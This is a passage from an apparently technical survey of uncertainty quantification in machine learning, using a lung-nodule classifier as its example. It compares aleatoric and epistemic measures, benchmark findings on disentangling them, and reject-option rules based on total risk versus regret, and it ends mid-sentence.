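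The models' disagreement matters once someone can say which model is right. For the second scan, knowing this would reduce the loss of the best action from 0.3 to 0.1, and that reduction of 0.2 is twice the penalty for asking. For the borderline nodule, it would make no difference because the models agree.

Even so, a high epistemic score doesn't by itself justify asking a person. A colleague who can consult only the same ensemble will do no better than the system, and asking that colleague about the second scan has an expected loss of 0.6. Asking can also be worthwhile when the score is zero. The models agree on 0.5 for the borderline nodule because they all receive the same single image. A radiologist who has last year's scan may be able to tell whether the nodule has grown, and if that reduces the error rate to 5%, asking has an expected loss of 0.15. With the losses assumed here, asking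 is better than abstaining whenever the person is wrong less than 20% of the time. The mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters doesn't measure this benefit, because the radiologist's extra knowledge is about the patient.

Collecting data brings future cases into the calculation. Suppose that a dataset costing 5 would settle which model is right for all scans of the second type. The system could then answer them itself at a cost of 0.1 each, whereas consulting the expert every time costs 0.2. Over $N$ scans the two plans cost

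$$5+0.1N\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2N,$$

which are equal at $N=50$. A hospital that expects 200 such scans would pay 25 with the dataset and 40 without it, while one that plans to replace the machine after 30 scans should keep asking. If no expert is available and the alternative is to abstain, the data save 0.2 per scan and pay for themselves after 25. If the dataset has only an even chance of settling the question, the break-even point against asking doubles to 100. For borderline nodules, no number of future scans would recover the cost.

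This comparison assumes that the system learns nothing from the expert's replies. If the hospital recorded them, the first reply would reveal which model is right, giving the hospital for 0.1 the information that the dataset provides for 5. Real replies are noisier, but the value of collecting data still depends on what the hospital could learn by other means.

### Two words for seven quantities

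Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute much of the confusion in the field to the use of two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for too many ideas. Researchers want to know how uncertain a prediction is, how far more data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model predicts, and how much the outcomes vary. Bickford Smith and colleagues found "aleatoric" used for four quantities and "epistemic" for three in the influential papers that Gal, Kendall and others published in 2016 and 2017.

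| Word | Quantity | What it would be for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the prediction after unlimited training data | What the classifier could never learn about a scan |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that generates the training data | How much outcomes vary at the three original hospitals |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the evaluation data | How much outcomes vary wherever somebody tests the classifier |
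| Aleatoric | Expected entropy under the currently plausible models | The average noise according to today's ensemble |
| Epistemic | Fall in predictive entropy from unlimited training data | How much more certain the classifier would become |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the parameters | How many settings of the network remain plausible |
| Epistemic | Mutual information between outcome and parameters | How much today's ensemble disagrees |

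Some of these coincide in special cases, but they generally differ. If the new clinic treats sicker patients, outcomes there may vary more or less than at the original hospitals. Doubt about a network's parameters also need not imply doubt about its prediction for a patient. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions.

The last row matters most in practice, because developers often interpret mutual information as the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this interpretation on a model that learns a fair coin's probability of heads from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tosses. They found that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of that amount when the model has little data.

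A single toss shows why. Suppose that the coin is fair, but the model starts with every bias equally plausible. After one toss lands heads, the model gives heads a probability of 2/3, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. The mutual information is 0.20 bits, which means that unlimited tosses would lower the entropy to 0.72 bits on average over all the coins that the model considers plausible. For this coin, unlimited tosses would raise the entropy to 1 bit, an increase of 0.08 bits.

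A model can therefore become more uncertain as it improves. In the curved-boundary experiments, Alamri and colleagues found that a neural network trained on few examples was overconfident, and that more data made it less certain and brought its predictions closer to the truth.

Mutual information may still be a good way to choose which example to label next. In the coin experiment, it tracked the immediate gain in knowledge about the parameters more closely than the long-run change in the prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this explains its success in active learning, where the next few labels matter more than an infinite supply of them.

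### Fitting the measure to the task

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2026) keeps the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but derives both from a loss. Total uncertainty is the expected loss when the system predicts with the averaged probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if the system learned the true probabilities before predicting. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, so it is the value of the information in the true probabilities.

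Log loss reproduces the entropy split. Brier loss sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and zero-one loss counts errors. The table compares all three on the scan for which the models give 0.9 or 0.1 and on another for which they give 0.9 or 0.6. Each entry shows total uncertainty as the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

| Loss | Half give 0.9, half give 0.1 | Half give 0.9, half give 0.6 |
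|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 1 = 0.47 + 0.53 | 0.81 = 0.72 + 0.09 |
| Brier | 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.32 | 0.375 = 0.33 + 0.045 |
| Zero-one | 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |

In the right-hand column, the models give different probabilities that the nodule is malignant, but all are above one half. Learning which model is right would not change the answer, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero under the zero-one loss but positive under the other two losses.

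Hofman and colleagues then ask which measure works best for three tasks. For abstention, they prove that a system that may decline some share of its cases does best, averaged over all possible shares, by declining those with the highest expected loss. It should therefore rank cases by total uncertainty, computed with the same loss used to score its answers. An experiment supported this, in which a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, predicted the type of forest cover from map data. Matching the losses helped most when the goal was to avoid errors.

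Mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar images. With it, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 85.2% for the Brier version of epistemic uncertainty and 76.2% for the zero-one version. The zero-one version needed the fewest labels in active learning on handwritten digits and medical images. Hofman and colleagues explain that a label helps most where plausible models disagree about which class is most likely.

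These results partly support both sides. Total uncertainty, whatever its source, worked best for abstention, but epistemic scores worked best for the other two tasks. Mutual information succeeded at spotting unfamiliar images even though it was not derived from a decision, since detection has no loss until somebody specifies what will happen to the flagged images. Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking could change with a different kind of unfamiliar image.

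Choosing among these three losses would make no difference to abstention on the lung scans. As Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the work, all three measures of total uncertainty rank cases in the same order when there are only two classes. A hospital that declined the most uncertain tenth of its scans would decline the same ones under each loss. The choice begins to matter when there are three or more diagnoses, or when costs are unequal, such as the 10 and 1 above.

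The available actions matter as much as the loss function. The zero in the right-hand column holds only if the system has to answer. Suppose it can also abstain, at a loss of 0.3. Without further information it answers "malignant", with an expected loss of 0.25. If further information showed that the true probability was 0.9, it would still answer, with an expected loss of 0.1. If the probability turned out to be 0.6, answering would have an expected loss of 0.4, so it would abstain instead. The average expected loss falls to 0.2, so the information is now worth 0.05.

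In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to how researchers test uncertainty scores. Mutual information and the variance between predictions estimate regret, the part of the expected loss that a predictor knowing the true probabilities would avoid. The paper therefore judges the scores by how well they identify regret, and also compares them on the usual tasks.

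### When nobody knows the decision in advance

Those who favor separating the sources of uncertainty can reply that designers often do not know what decision their system will serve. A company that sells the nodule classifier to forty hospitals does not know how each hospital weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation, or which hospitals have a specialist on call. A warning that a scan looks unlike the training data is useful to all of them. One hospital might call its specialist, another might repeat the scan, and the company might pay for labeled scans from the same machine.

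Bickford Smith and colleagues concede that the loss can be hard to specify, and mention fallbacks such as treating it as random. The company could also give each hospital the separate predictions of its models, so that the hospital could calculate its own expected losses. That would support many decisions without sorting the uncertainty into two kinds, though it would be more work for the hospitals than using a warning light.

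Diagnosing uncertainty by its source can also save work. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives the example of a levee, where the highest future water level is aleatory and the parameters of its distribution are epistemic. No available measurement would reveal next decade's highest flood, so an engineer can average over the possible levels and ask only how the choice of levee depends on the parameters. The same shortcut would mislead a hospital that classed its uncertainty about the borderline nodule as irreducible and never considered a second scan.

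Some defenders of the distinction now make this dependence part of it. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and others argued in 2026 that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a setup that states whether the data, the features or the family of models may change. On that reading, both sides agree that the labels mean little until someone says what can change, but they still disagree about whether one must also name the loss.

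Distributional uncertainty poses a harder problem for the decision-first approach, because the expected loss is calculated from the model's own probabilities. If the classifier returns 0.97 for the scan from the unfamiliar machine, and every model in the ensemble agrees, the calculated expected loss from answering is only 0.03, which favours answering. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that uncertainty alone cannot show whether a model is trustworthy, and call for checks against an outside reference. If the clinic labels a sample of its scans and finds that such confident answers are right only 60% of the time, the expected loss from answering rises to 0.4, and the system should abstain. Until the clinic has labelled that sample, a separate score for unfamiliarity may be the only warning.

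## The case that current methods cannot tell them apart

Some researchers accept that data uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty differ in principle but doubt that current methods measure them separately. If they are right, a hospital that orders biopsies when the data uncertainty score is high and buys labels when the epistemic uncertainty score is high will often choose the wrong action, even if the policy would be sensible with accurate scores.

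### Scores that rise and fall together

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy formula applies to them. For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by expected entropy and by mutual information, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

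Correlations this high give a policy little basis for choosing among four actions, as Mukherjee and colleagues found with semantic entropy. A system that splits each score at its median, as CREDENCE does, would send half of the cases to a human or to data collection if the scores were unrelated. If the scores behave like two correlated normal variables, that share falls to about a fifth at a correlation of 0.78 and to about 4% at 0.99.

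Some correlation between the two uncertainties is unavoidable because ImageNet contains few ambiguous photographs for a model to learn from. To estimate how much this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues compared human annotators' disagreement about each image with the models' epistemic scores, and found correlations of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest of the correlation to the formulas used to estimate the two uncertainties.

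They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The distance was the best score for detecting corrupted photographs and was almost unrelated to annotators' disagreement. However, its training had included corruptions of the same severity as the test, and its lead disappeared at the next level of severity. A low correlation also doesn't prove that the scores are good, since random numbers would be uncorrelated with any score.

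All the ImageNet models were fully trained on a very large dataset, which leaves relatively little epistemic uncertainty to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on little data might behave differently. A hospital would most want to know whether to buy labels for models like these.

### What single labels can teach

Networks that learn to output their own uncertainty, such as Prior Networks, face a theoretical objection. If half of a group of similar-looking nodules are malignant, log loss pulls an ordinary classifier's prediction towards 0.5, even though each scan is labelled only "malignant" or "benign". A network that outputs a distribution over probabilities also has to learn how sure to be of that 0.5, but the labels don't contain this information because none of them gives a range of probabilities.

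Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show problems with two common losses. The simpler one averages the ordinary loss over the distribution that the network outputs. Suppose a coin lands heads. A network that puts all its weight on a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, while one that spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1 has an average loss of 1. Both predict heads with probability 0.5, so the second network's loss is higher only because it spreads its weight. After one head and one tail, the loss is lowest for a network that is already completely certain the coin is fair, so more tosses could not make it more certain.

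The usual remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of this penalty and $s$ the share of heads among the tosses. With log loss and a penalty on every example, the distribution with the lowest loss is

$$\mathrm{Dir}\!\left(1+\frac{s}{\lambda},\;1+\frac{1-s}{\lambda}\right).$$

For a coin that lands heads half the time, $\lambda=1$ gives Dir(1.5, 1.5), which is nearly flat, and $\lambda=0.01$ gives Dir(51, 51), which is sharply peaked. The number of tosses does not appear in the formula, so the developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines how much uncertainty the network reports. Bengs and colleagues prove for a wider class of losses that the learner's distribution never concentrates on the true probability if the weight is too high, and is sharply peaked from the start if the weight is too low.

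In their simulations of ten tosses of a fair coin, the fitted distribution had an entropy of 0 with a penalty weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1, and almost 10, about the maximum, with a weight of 10. More tosses did reduce the entropy in these simulations, as they would if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. But after 100,000 tosses the entropy still ranged from 0 to 4.9, depending on the weight.

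Malinin and Gales's improved loss has a similar weakness. It gives Dir(51, 51) for the borderline nodule because of the 50/50 split and the target precision the developers chose. The result would be the same whether the archive held two similar nodules or two hundred. A Prior Network may still react to an unfamiliar scanner, because it trains on unfamiliar images, but its precision does not measure how many similar cases were in its training data.

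### Ignorance that looks like noise

Bayesian methods and ensembles get their spread from many plausible models, so this proof does not cover them. They still depend on the entropy formula, and Wimmer and colleagues object that its aleatoric part is only an average over those models. When training data are scarce, that average may be far from the true noise.

The nodule type that the three hospitals have seen only four times shows how large the error can be. Suppose that nodules of this type are always malignant, so there is no data uncertainty. After four such cases, a Bayesian learner that began with every probability equally plausible gives malignancy a probability of 5/6. Its total uncertainty is 0.65 bits, which the formula splits into 0.55 bits of aleatoric and 0.10 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A policy that relied on this split would class the uncertainty as mostly irreducible and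 would not buy labels. Yet after a hundred cases, the aleatoric part would be only 0.07 bits.

As with the single coin toss, the formula is right on average over everything the learner treats as plausible, but it does not reliably indicate whether more data would help with this type of nodule.

Wimmer and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, which should leave the true noise unchanged, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell. When they reduced image resolution to as little as 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate generally stayed low and almost constant. They also trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Both scores rose for an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic score rose for a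 Laplace approximation, which samples variations of a single trained network. Total uncertainty changed fairly sensibly in all these experiments. In Heiss and colleagues' ensembles of language models, aleatoric scores showed no consistent trend as the data grew, which suggests that the problem is worse in some settings than in others.

Another of their objections is less persuasive. They argue that an epistemic score should depend on how widely the plausible models spread and not on where they lie. Mutual information depends on both. It is 0.03 bits when two equally plausible models give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.11 bits when they give 0.8 and 1. Whether that is a defect depends on the loss. Learning which model is right is worth more in the second case under log loss, but it is worth the same in both cases under Brier loss, so the Brier version of the epistemic score is 0.02 each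 time.

### Errors that every network shares

An ensemble also misses errors that all its members make. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, start from the standard breakdown of squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome, $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over all the networks that could have resulted from other training sets and other random starting points. Then

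$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Suppose that nodules like this patient's will be 8 mm wide on average in three months, with a variance of 1 mm², and that every network in an ensemble predicts 6 mm. Their average squared error is 5 mm², of which 1 comes from noise and 4 from predicting 2 mm too low. Only the noise is data uncertainty, so the aleatoric variance should be 1 and the epistemic variance 4. Networks that learn the noise level from their own errors will instead give an aleatoric variance of 5, and an epistemic variance of 0 because their predictions are identical. Alamri and colleagues' logistic regression made the same kind of error because it could only fit a straight boundary. Jiménez and colleagues show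 that flexible networks make it too, because developers constrain them during training to stop them from memorising the data.

Ensembles also capture only part of the variance. A network's prediction depends on which examples are in its training set and on random parts of training, such as the starting weights. The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same examples, so their predictions differ only because of the randomness in training. Four other patients with the rare nodule might have led to a different estimate, but every network in the hospital's ensemble was trained on the same four.

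To measure the gap, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where noise is low, and slowly on the right, where it is high. They drew twenty training sets and trained ten networks on each to see how much predictions actually varied. An ensemble of ten networks captured the variation from training but not from the data. On the left, where the ensemble missed the oscillations, it overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty. The other methods they tested also underestimated the full variance, including ensembles whose members train on resampled data.

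Bias is largest where the true pattern is hard to learn, and extra data or a better model might help most there. Epistemic scores that miss this bias can therefore mislead even a policy that only ranks cases, though an underestimate of about the same size everywhere would do it little harm. Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to treat epistemic scores as lower bounds on the uncertainty they could reduce, and to check for bias separately on held-out data.

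### How correlated should the two scores be?

The correlation between two scores is hard to interpret without knowing how correlated the true quantities are. In July 2026 Paplhám and colleagues published an estimate of that true correlation. Most datasets have one label per image, which is not enough to calculate regret, so the team used images that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated the shares of annotators who chose each label as the true probabilities $p$. If the classifier predicts $q$, then under log loss the true aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of $p$, and the regret is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.

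On CIFAR-10H these two true quantities have a rank correlation of 0.87, so even a perfect pair of scores would be just as correlated. The correlations of 0.88 or more that Mucsányi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 are therefore not evidence of failure by themselves. The results for individual methods support this. An evidential network, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution directly, had two scores with a correlation of 0.999, and it was the best at ranking images by their regret. The method whose scores had the lowest correlation, −0.63, was the worst at this ranking and did worse than a random ordering.

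The defence applies to little beyond CIFAR-10H, but Paplhám and colleagues also used DCIC, a group of eight image collections that includes plankton, microscopy and tree species, and APPA-REAL, a set of face photos with many people's guesses of each person's age.

| Data and loss | Trained on one label per image | Trained on the annotators' shares |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, log | 0.87 | not tested |
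| CIFAR-10H, zero-one | 0.22 | not tested |
| DCIC, log (range over eight datasets) | 0.12 to 0.68 | −0.16 to 0.62 |
| APPA-REAL, absolute error | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Each figure is the correlation between true aleatoric uncertainty and regret. The correlation is low under zero-one loss because regret under that loss is zero whenever the classifier picks the most likely class.

On every DCIC dataset, the correlation under log loss was higher when the networks were trained on one label per image. Such networks are probably overconfident about ambiguous images, which would make noise and regret high on the same images. Part of the 0.87 correlation may therefore come from ordinary training practice rather than from the images.

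The result also does not settle the dispute over ImageNet, which was not among the datasets. The estimate of 0.45 for ImageNet relied on the models' own epistemic scores, which would be too low wherever the models share a bias, whereas regret measured against annotators includes that bias. Even on the datasets where the true quantities do separate, combining a method's two scores was little better than using the better one alone, so it remains doubtful that current methods can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

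### Which method is best depends on the test

The larger aim of Paplhám and colleagues was to find out whether the usual tests of epistemic scores agree. They compared the epistemic scores of fourteen methods. In the regret test, a system declines the images with the highest scores, and the result is better the less regret remains on the images it accepts. The researchers average the remaining regret over all possible shares of declined images and rescale it so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. This measures only how well the scores order the images, so an evidential network came first even though its poor predictions left it with the most regret in absolute terms.

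The other tests were out-of-distribution detection, active learning, and selective prediction, which aims to reduce the total risk of the accepted answers. In the out-of-distribution test for CIFAR-10, the "near" images came from CIFAR-100 and the "far" ones from sources such as handwritten digits and house numbers. In active learning, each method started with 1,000 labelled images and chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds.

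| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of near unfamiliar images | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Detection of far unfamiliar images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret ranking from another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily arise by chance. On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at detecting unfamiliar images or choosing labels therefore barely predicts how well it identifies regret. The last row shows that the regret ranking is stable across training runs, so random variation between runs is not the only explanation. The DCIC medians leave out the three of eight datasets where that ranking was unstable. The faces are a partial exception, since methods that detected near unfamiliar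 images well also tended to identify regret well.

An ordinary ensemble came first on CIFAR-10H at both near detection and active learning, but eighth at identifying regret. SNGP, a single network designed to become less certain far from its training data, came twelfth at near detection but third at identifying regret. Developers commonly choose a method by its detection score, so they could end up with one that is poor at identifying which predictions more knowledge would improve.

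Even regret depends on the choice of loss. The rankings under log loss and Brier loss had a correlation of only 0.42, and the evidential network fell from first place under one loss to thirteenth under the other. This supports Bickford Smith and colleagues' demand that developers specify the loss before they measure uncertainty.

The close agreement with selective prediction arose because regret made up 69% of the true risk on CIFAR-10H, and the two quantities ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs in DCIC, regret was only 23% of the risk when networks learned from the annotators' shares, and the agreement between the two rankings of methods fell to 0.25.

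### What annotators' disagreement can stand for

Both benchmarks treat disagreement among people as the true data uncertainty. For some tasks this is right by definition. In APPA-REAL, people vote on how old a person looks, so the spread of the votes is the spread of the outcome. The same is true for a system that predicts how readers will judge a comment.

For most tasks, disagreement among annotators is a substitute for data uncertainty. Annotators may disagree about a blurred photograph because it lacks the necessary detail, which is data uncertainty. They may also disagree because some of them are careless or can't tell two species apart. They can also agree and be wrong. Even fifty labels leave some sampling error. If people are evenly split about an image, the observed share will typically be off by about seven percentage points.

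Paplhám and colleagues point out that regret measured against annotators also combines the effects of too little data, an unsuitable model and imperfect training in a single value. A high value shows that a better predictor could exist, but a developer cannot tell from it whether to collect labels or change the model.

Radiologists' opinions would differ especially widely from patients' outcomes for the nodule classifier. Fifty radiologists might all call a nodule benign even though a tenth of the nodules that look like it prove malignant. They might also disagree about an image that anyone who had learned to read its features could diagnose with certainty. A proper reference would need biopsy results or long-term follow-up from many patients with similar scans.

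## Abstaining on total risk or on reducible risk

Suppose the hospital lets its classifier abstain, which makes the patient wait for another test. One possible rule compares the loss from this delay with the total expected loss from answering. Another compares it only with the regret, the part of the expected loss that a predictor knowing the true probabilities would avoid. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions even when every scan comes from the three original hospitals, so that no input is unfamiliar.

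### Chow's rule

Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss from the system's best answer for input $x$, and let $c$ be the cost of abstaining. Each input adds $r(x)$ to the average cost if the system answers and $c$ if it abstains. The decision about one input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so the system minimises the average by taking the cheaper option every time:

$$\text{abstain if } r(x)>c,\qquad\text{otherwise answer.}$$

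This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If every error has a loss of 1, $r(x)$ is one minus the probability of the most likely class. With two classes, the system then abstains when the probability of malignancy is between $c$ and $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability. When $c = 0.2$, it only has to know whether the probability is below 0.2, above 0.8 or in between.

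Unequal losses shift the band of probabilities in which the hospital should abstain. Suppose again that the loss is 10 for leaving a cancer untreated, 1 for an unnecessary operation and 0.3 for abstaining. The hospital should leave the nodule alone if the chance of malignancy is below 3%, operate if it is above 70%, and abstain in between.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rate of abstention. Suppose raising the threshold slightly past 0.2 lets the system answer another 5% of all cases. Each of those cases has an error probability of about 0.2, so the change adds errors on about 1% of all cases. As long as the probabilities are right, a developer can work out the full trade-off between errors and abstentions by counting abstentions at each threshold, without knowing any outcomes.

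Often nobody can say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, for instance because delays and missed cancers have no common unit. The hospital could instead set a maximum error rate for the answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both goals lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on $r(x)$. The same holds for an imperfect classifier, if $r(x)$ is the true expected loss of the answers it gives.

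The threshold can be well above the target. For example, if three equally large groups of scans have error rates of 1%, 10% and 40%, and the target is 5%, the best policy answers the whole first group and a random 80% of the second. This brings the average error on answered scans to exactly 5%. The threshold is 10%, because the low error rate in the first group offsets the higher rate in the second.

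### When the probabilities are estimates

Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, which a system has to estimate from data. The simplest approach is to use the single best estimate in their place, but this ignores model uncertainty. All four of the rare nodules in the hospitals' records were malignant, so the best-fitting estimate of the probability of malignancy for that type is 100%. The system would then calculate zero risk of error and never abstain on that type.

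The Bayesian learner described earlier estimates the chance at 5/6, so its expected error rate is 1/6. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, write the expected loss of such a learner's best answer as $T(x,D)$, where $D$ is the training data. This is the total uncertainty, in units of the loss. The argument for Chow's rule still applies, so the system should abstain when $T(x,D)$ exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. If that loss is 0.1, the system should abstain on the rare nodule.

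This "Bayesian reject option", or total rule, treats all sources of uncertainty the same. An expected error rate of 1/6 counts equally whether it comes from noise or from having seen only four cases. Hofman and colleagues warn that abstaining on the aleatoric or epistemic part alone "can be misleading". They also question the common practice of judging each part by how well it guides abstention, since neither is the right score for that task.

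The total rule still depends on good estimates of the class probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of multisensor remote-sensing images, shows that a single threshold is not optimal when these estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a classifier's probabilities are too high only when it predicts "malignant", the hospital could require a higher probability before accepting that answer.

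Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. With that ranking, a classifier with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of cases without error. They attribute the shortfall to noise in the outcomes, a model too simple for the task, a poor ranking of the cases, the limited size of the test sample, and practical problems such as incomplete training or a shift in the data. No score can remove the part caused by noise. For example, if half of a group of nodules that look alike are malignant, nothing in the image can be used to rank the correct answers first.

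They also find that the usual correction for overconfidence does little to close the gap, because it rescales the scores without changing their order much. Rescaling can still matter when abstaining carries a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining. A classifier that reports 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time will answer when it should abstain. Rescaling fixes that mistake but not a wrong ranking. The JUCAL method of Heiss and colleagues can also change the ranking, because it adjusts the confidence of an ensemble's members separately from their disagreement. Separating the sources of uncertainty might therefore improve even a rule that depends only on their total.

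### Abstaining on regret

Franc and Paplham propose a different objective, the "epistemic reject option". If the system answers, its cost is its own loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. If it abstains, it pays a fixed fee $\delta$. The expected cost of answering is then the regret, $E(x,D)$, and the same case-by-case comparison gives the optimal rule:

$$\text{abstain if } E(x,D)>\delta,\qquad E(x,D)=T(x,D)-A(x,D).$$

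Here $A(x,D)$ is the expected loss of the ideal predictor, averaged over the plausible models.

The regret is zero for the borderline nodule because every plausible model gives 0.5. The system therefore always answers under the regret rule and is wrong half the time, but no predictor could do better from the same image. The rare nodule has an expected error rate of 1/6, but its regret under zero-one loss is only about 0.005. Nearly all the probabilities that remain plausible after four malignant cases are above one half, so learning the true one would almost never change the answer. If the cost is 0.1 in both rules, the system would abstain on the rare nodule under the total-risk rule and answer under the regret rule.

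Under log loss, this regret is the mutual information. Franc and Paplham can therefore answer the objections of Wimmer and colleagues by saying that mutual information is the right quantity for this objective under log loss, whatever properties a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have in general.

### A line through ten points

Franc and Paplham illustrate the rules with a simple regression problem. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. The outcome is $0.5x+1$ on average, with noise whose variance grows from left to right:

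$$v(x)=0.1+0.04(x+8)^2.$$

The system is given the noise variance but has to estimate the line's slope and intercept from ten points. Under squared loss, $T(x,D)=v(x)+E(x,D)$, where $E$ is the variance due to uncertainty about the line.

Suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 2 under the total rule. The noise variance is below 2 only when $(x+8)^2<47.5$, that is, for $x$ between about −14.9 and −1.1. About 87% of inputs lie above −1.1, and the system abstains on all of them because of noise alone, so more data would not change these decisions.

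$E$ depends on where the ten points fall and on what the system assumed about the line beforehand. The table uses the average information from ten such points and the prior variances from Franc and Paplham's later simulation, which are 1 for the intercept and 0.1 for the slope. The fee under the regret rule is 1, as in their example.

| Input $x$ | Noise $v$ | Regret $E$ | Total $T$ | Total rule (cost 2) | Regret rule (fee 1) |
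|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 1.97 | Answer | Abstain |
| −2 | 1.54 | 0.43 | 1.97 | Answer | Answer |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0.21 | 2.87 | Abstain | Answer |
| 2 | 4.10 | 0.55 | 4.65 | Abstain | Answer |
| 4 | 5.86 | 1.45 | 7.31 | Abstain | Abstain |

Under the regret rule, the system answers between about −3.6 and 3.2, which covers almost every input, and abstains far from the data on both sides. Under the total rule, it answers only between about −4.1 and −1.9, which covers 3% of inputs. At −4, the system answers under the total rule but abstains under the regret rule, because there is so little noise that the total stays under 2, although its estimate of the line is very uncertain there.

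These ranges depend on the starting assumptions. If the system assumed nothing about the line, the same ten points would leave the total above 2 everywhere, so it would never answer under the total rule. Under the regret rule it would answer for inputs between about −2.0 and 1.5, or 91% of the time. With unlimited data the regret disappears, so the system answers every input under the regret rule but still only about 13% under the total rule.

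Franc and Paplham also simulated 3,000 random cubic curves for each of several training-set sizes and measured the regret on the answered inputs. The regret rule did best at every size. With little data, the total rule did nearly as well because regret made up much of the total. As the data grew, noise dominated the total, so the total rule ordered inputs almost by noise alone. The simulation mainly confirms the theory, because it scores the rules on regret, which the regret rule minimises by design, and because the system is given the noise and the right family of curves.

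### Who should use which rule

The choice between the rules depends on what happens after the system abstains. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost $c(x)$ that can differ from one input to the next. Suppose that cost is $A(x,D)+\delta$. The system should then abstain when

$$T(x,D)>A(x,D)+\delta,\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad E(x,D)>\delta.$$

The regret rule is therefore Chow's rule for someone who can pay $\delta$ to replace the system's answer with the ideal predictor's. The ideal predictor uses the same features and its answers are still subject to the noise, so there is no reason to pay for its answer on a borderline nodule.

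A patient who can get a biopsy, by contrast, can settle the diagnosis for a roughly fixed price, whether the uncertainty came from noise or from a lack of data. Anyone who is harmed by every error and can abstain for a fixed penalty should use the total rule, because a prediction with low regret can still be wrong half the time.

The regret rule suits a designer who wants to find where the model falls short of the best possible one. Under the total rule, the model could abstain on so many borderline nodules that the cases a better model would get right become hard to find. A hospital might also use regret to judge a supplier, because it would be unfair to blame the supplier for noise that no classifier could remove.

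Researchers still confuse the two. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, describe a system that abstains when its "epistemic uncertainty" is high. They add an abstain output $\hat p_0$ to a classifier with $C$ classes and train it to maximise

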